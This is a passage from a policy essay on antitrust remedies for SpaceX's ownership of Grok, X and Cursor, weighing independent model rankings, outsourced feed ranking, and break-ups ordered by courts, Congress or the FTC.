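Funding could create a new conflict of interest, as it did when Arena sold evaluations to companies it ranks and when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. A common fund that paid for tests of every model, like the one that paid auditors in Gujarat, would give each developer less influence over the tests.

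SpaceX would still need private tests to improve Grok, so a sensible separation would cover only published rankings that compare Grok with its rivals. A US law that stopped SpaceX from publishing its own results would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds, so an independent ranking alongside the company's own results may be more realistic.

### Separating the feed from everything else

A government could instead let SpaceX keep X and Grok but require it to hand the ranking of posts to an independent company. Musk could no longer order engineers to promote his posts, and nobody with a stake in Grok would decide how many people saw complaints about it. This would address the concern about public opinion more directly than a sale of X, whose new owner might have products and political interests of its own.

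X would still write the contract. If it paid the ranking company according to how long people stayed on X, the company would still have a reason to promote posts that made them angry. If X could cancel at short notice, the company might avoid offending Musk without anyone asking it to. A long contract with a fixed fee would help, but would also give the company less reason to do the job well.

Ranking would be difficult to separate from the rest of X. It depends on X's records of what each user likes and reads, so a separate ranking company would need access to sensitive data. X would still remove illegal posts and label spam, and a label can hide a post before ranking. If X kept using Grok for those labels, Grok would still affect which criticism of itself people saw. The ranking company would have to control the labels too, or at least be free to ignore them.

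### Who wants separation, and who could order it

Supporters of separation mostly write about technology platforms in general. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, come close to a principle for AI when they write that in a competitive market each layer of the supply chain, such as chips, data or models, would have several rivals, and no company would operate on more than one. That test seems too strict. A bakery that sells its own bread works on two layers, but its customers have little to fear if there is another bakery across the street.

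Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, opposes early intervention. He argues that deals between platforms and AI developers usually divide the work efficiently, with platforms supplying money and computing power and developers supplying expertise. Developers also tend to work with several platforms at once. He points to Nokia and BlackBerry as companies that looked unbeatable before they collapsed.

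Barnett's evidence is mainly about partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, so it carries less weight for SpaceX, which owns the model and the platforms outright. His warning about timing applies more widely. For example, if a court had broken up the leading phone makers in 2006, it would have addressed a problem that the iPhone was about to remove.

A US court can order a company's break-up after finding an illegal monopoly, but this seems unlikely to work against Grok because courts rarely treat a company with less than half of a market as a monopolist. In March 2025, Google estimated that Grok handled 75 million queries a day, one sixteenth of ChatGPT's total.

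A challenge to SpaceX's acquisitions would be more plausible. The US District Court for the District of Columbia distinguished Chrome, which Google had built itself, from businesses acquired through illegal mergers, for which a sale is the natural remedy. SpaceX bought both Cursor and the company that owned X. The government would still have to show that a purchase threatened competition. That would be difficult for Cursor because programmers have other tools, and for X because Musk already controlled both companies in the deal.

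Delay would make either sale harder. Cursor was an independent company until August 2026 and could probably become one again fairly easily. But after several years of sharing staff, data and computing systems with Cursor, SpaceX could argue, as Google did about Chrome, that it no longer works on its own.

Congress could avoid these hurdles by passing a law like the one for banks, which set out a principle and left the exceptions to a regulator. Khan also thinks the Federal Trade Commission could write a general rule under its power to ban unfair methods of competition, though it would have less freedom to tailor the rule to particular companies. She recommends reviewing any separation every two or three years. That may be too slow for AI, since Cursor went from an independent company to a SpaceX subsidiary to a product named after Grok in less than four months.
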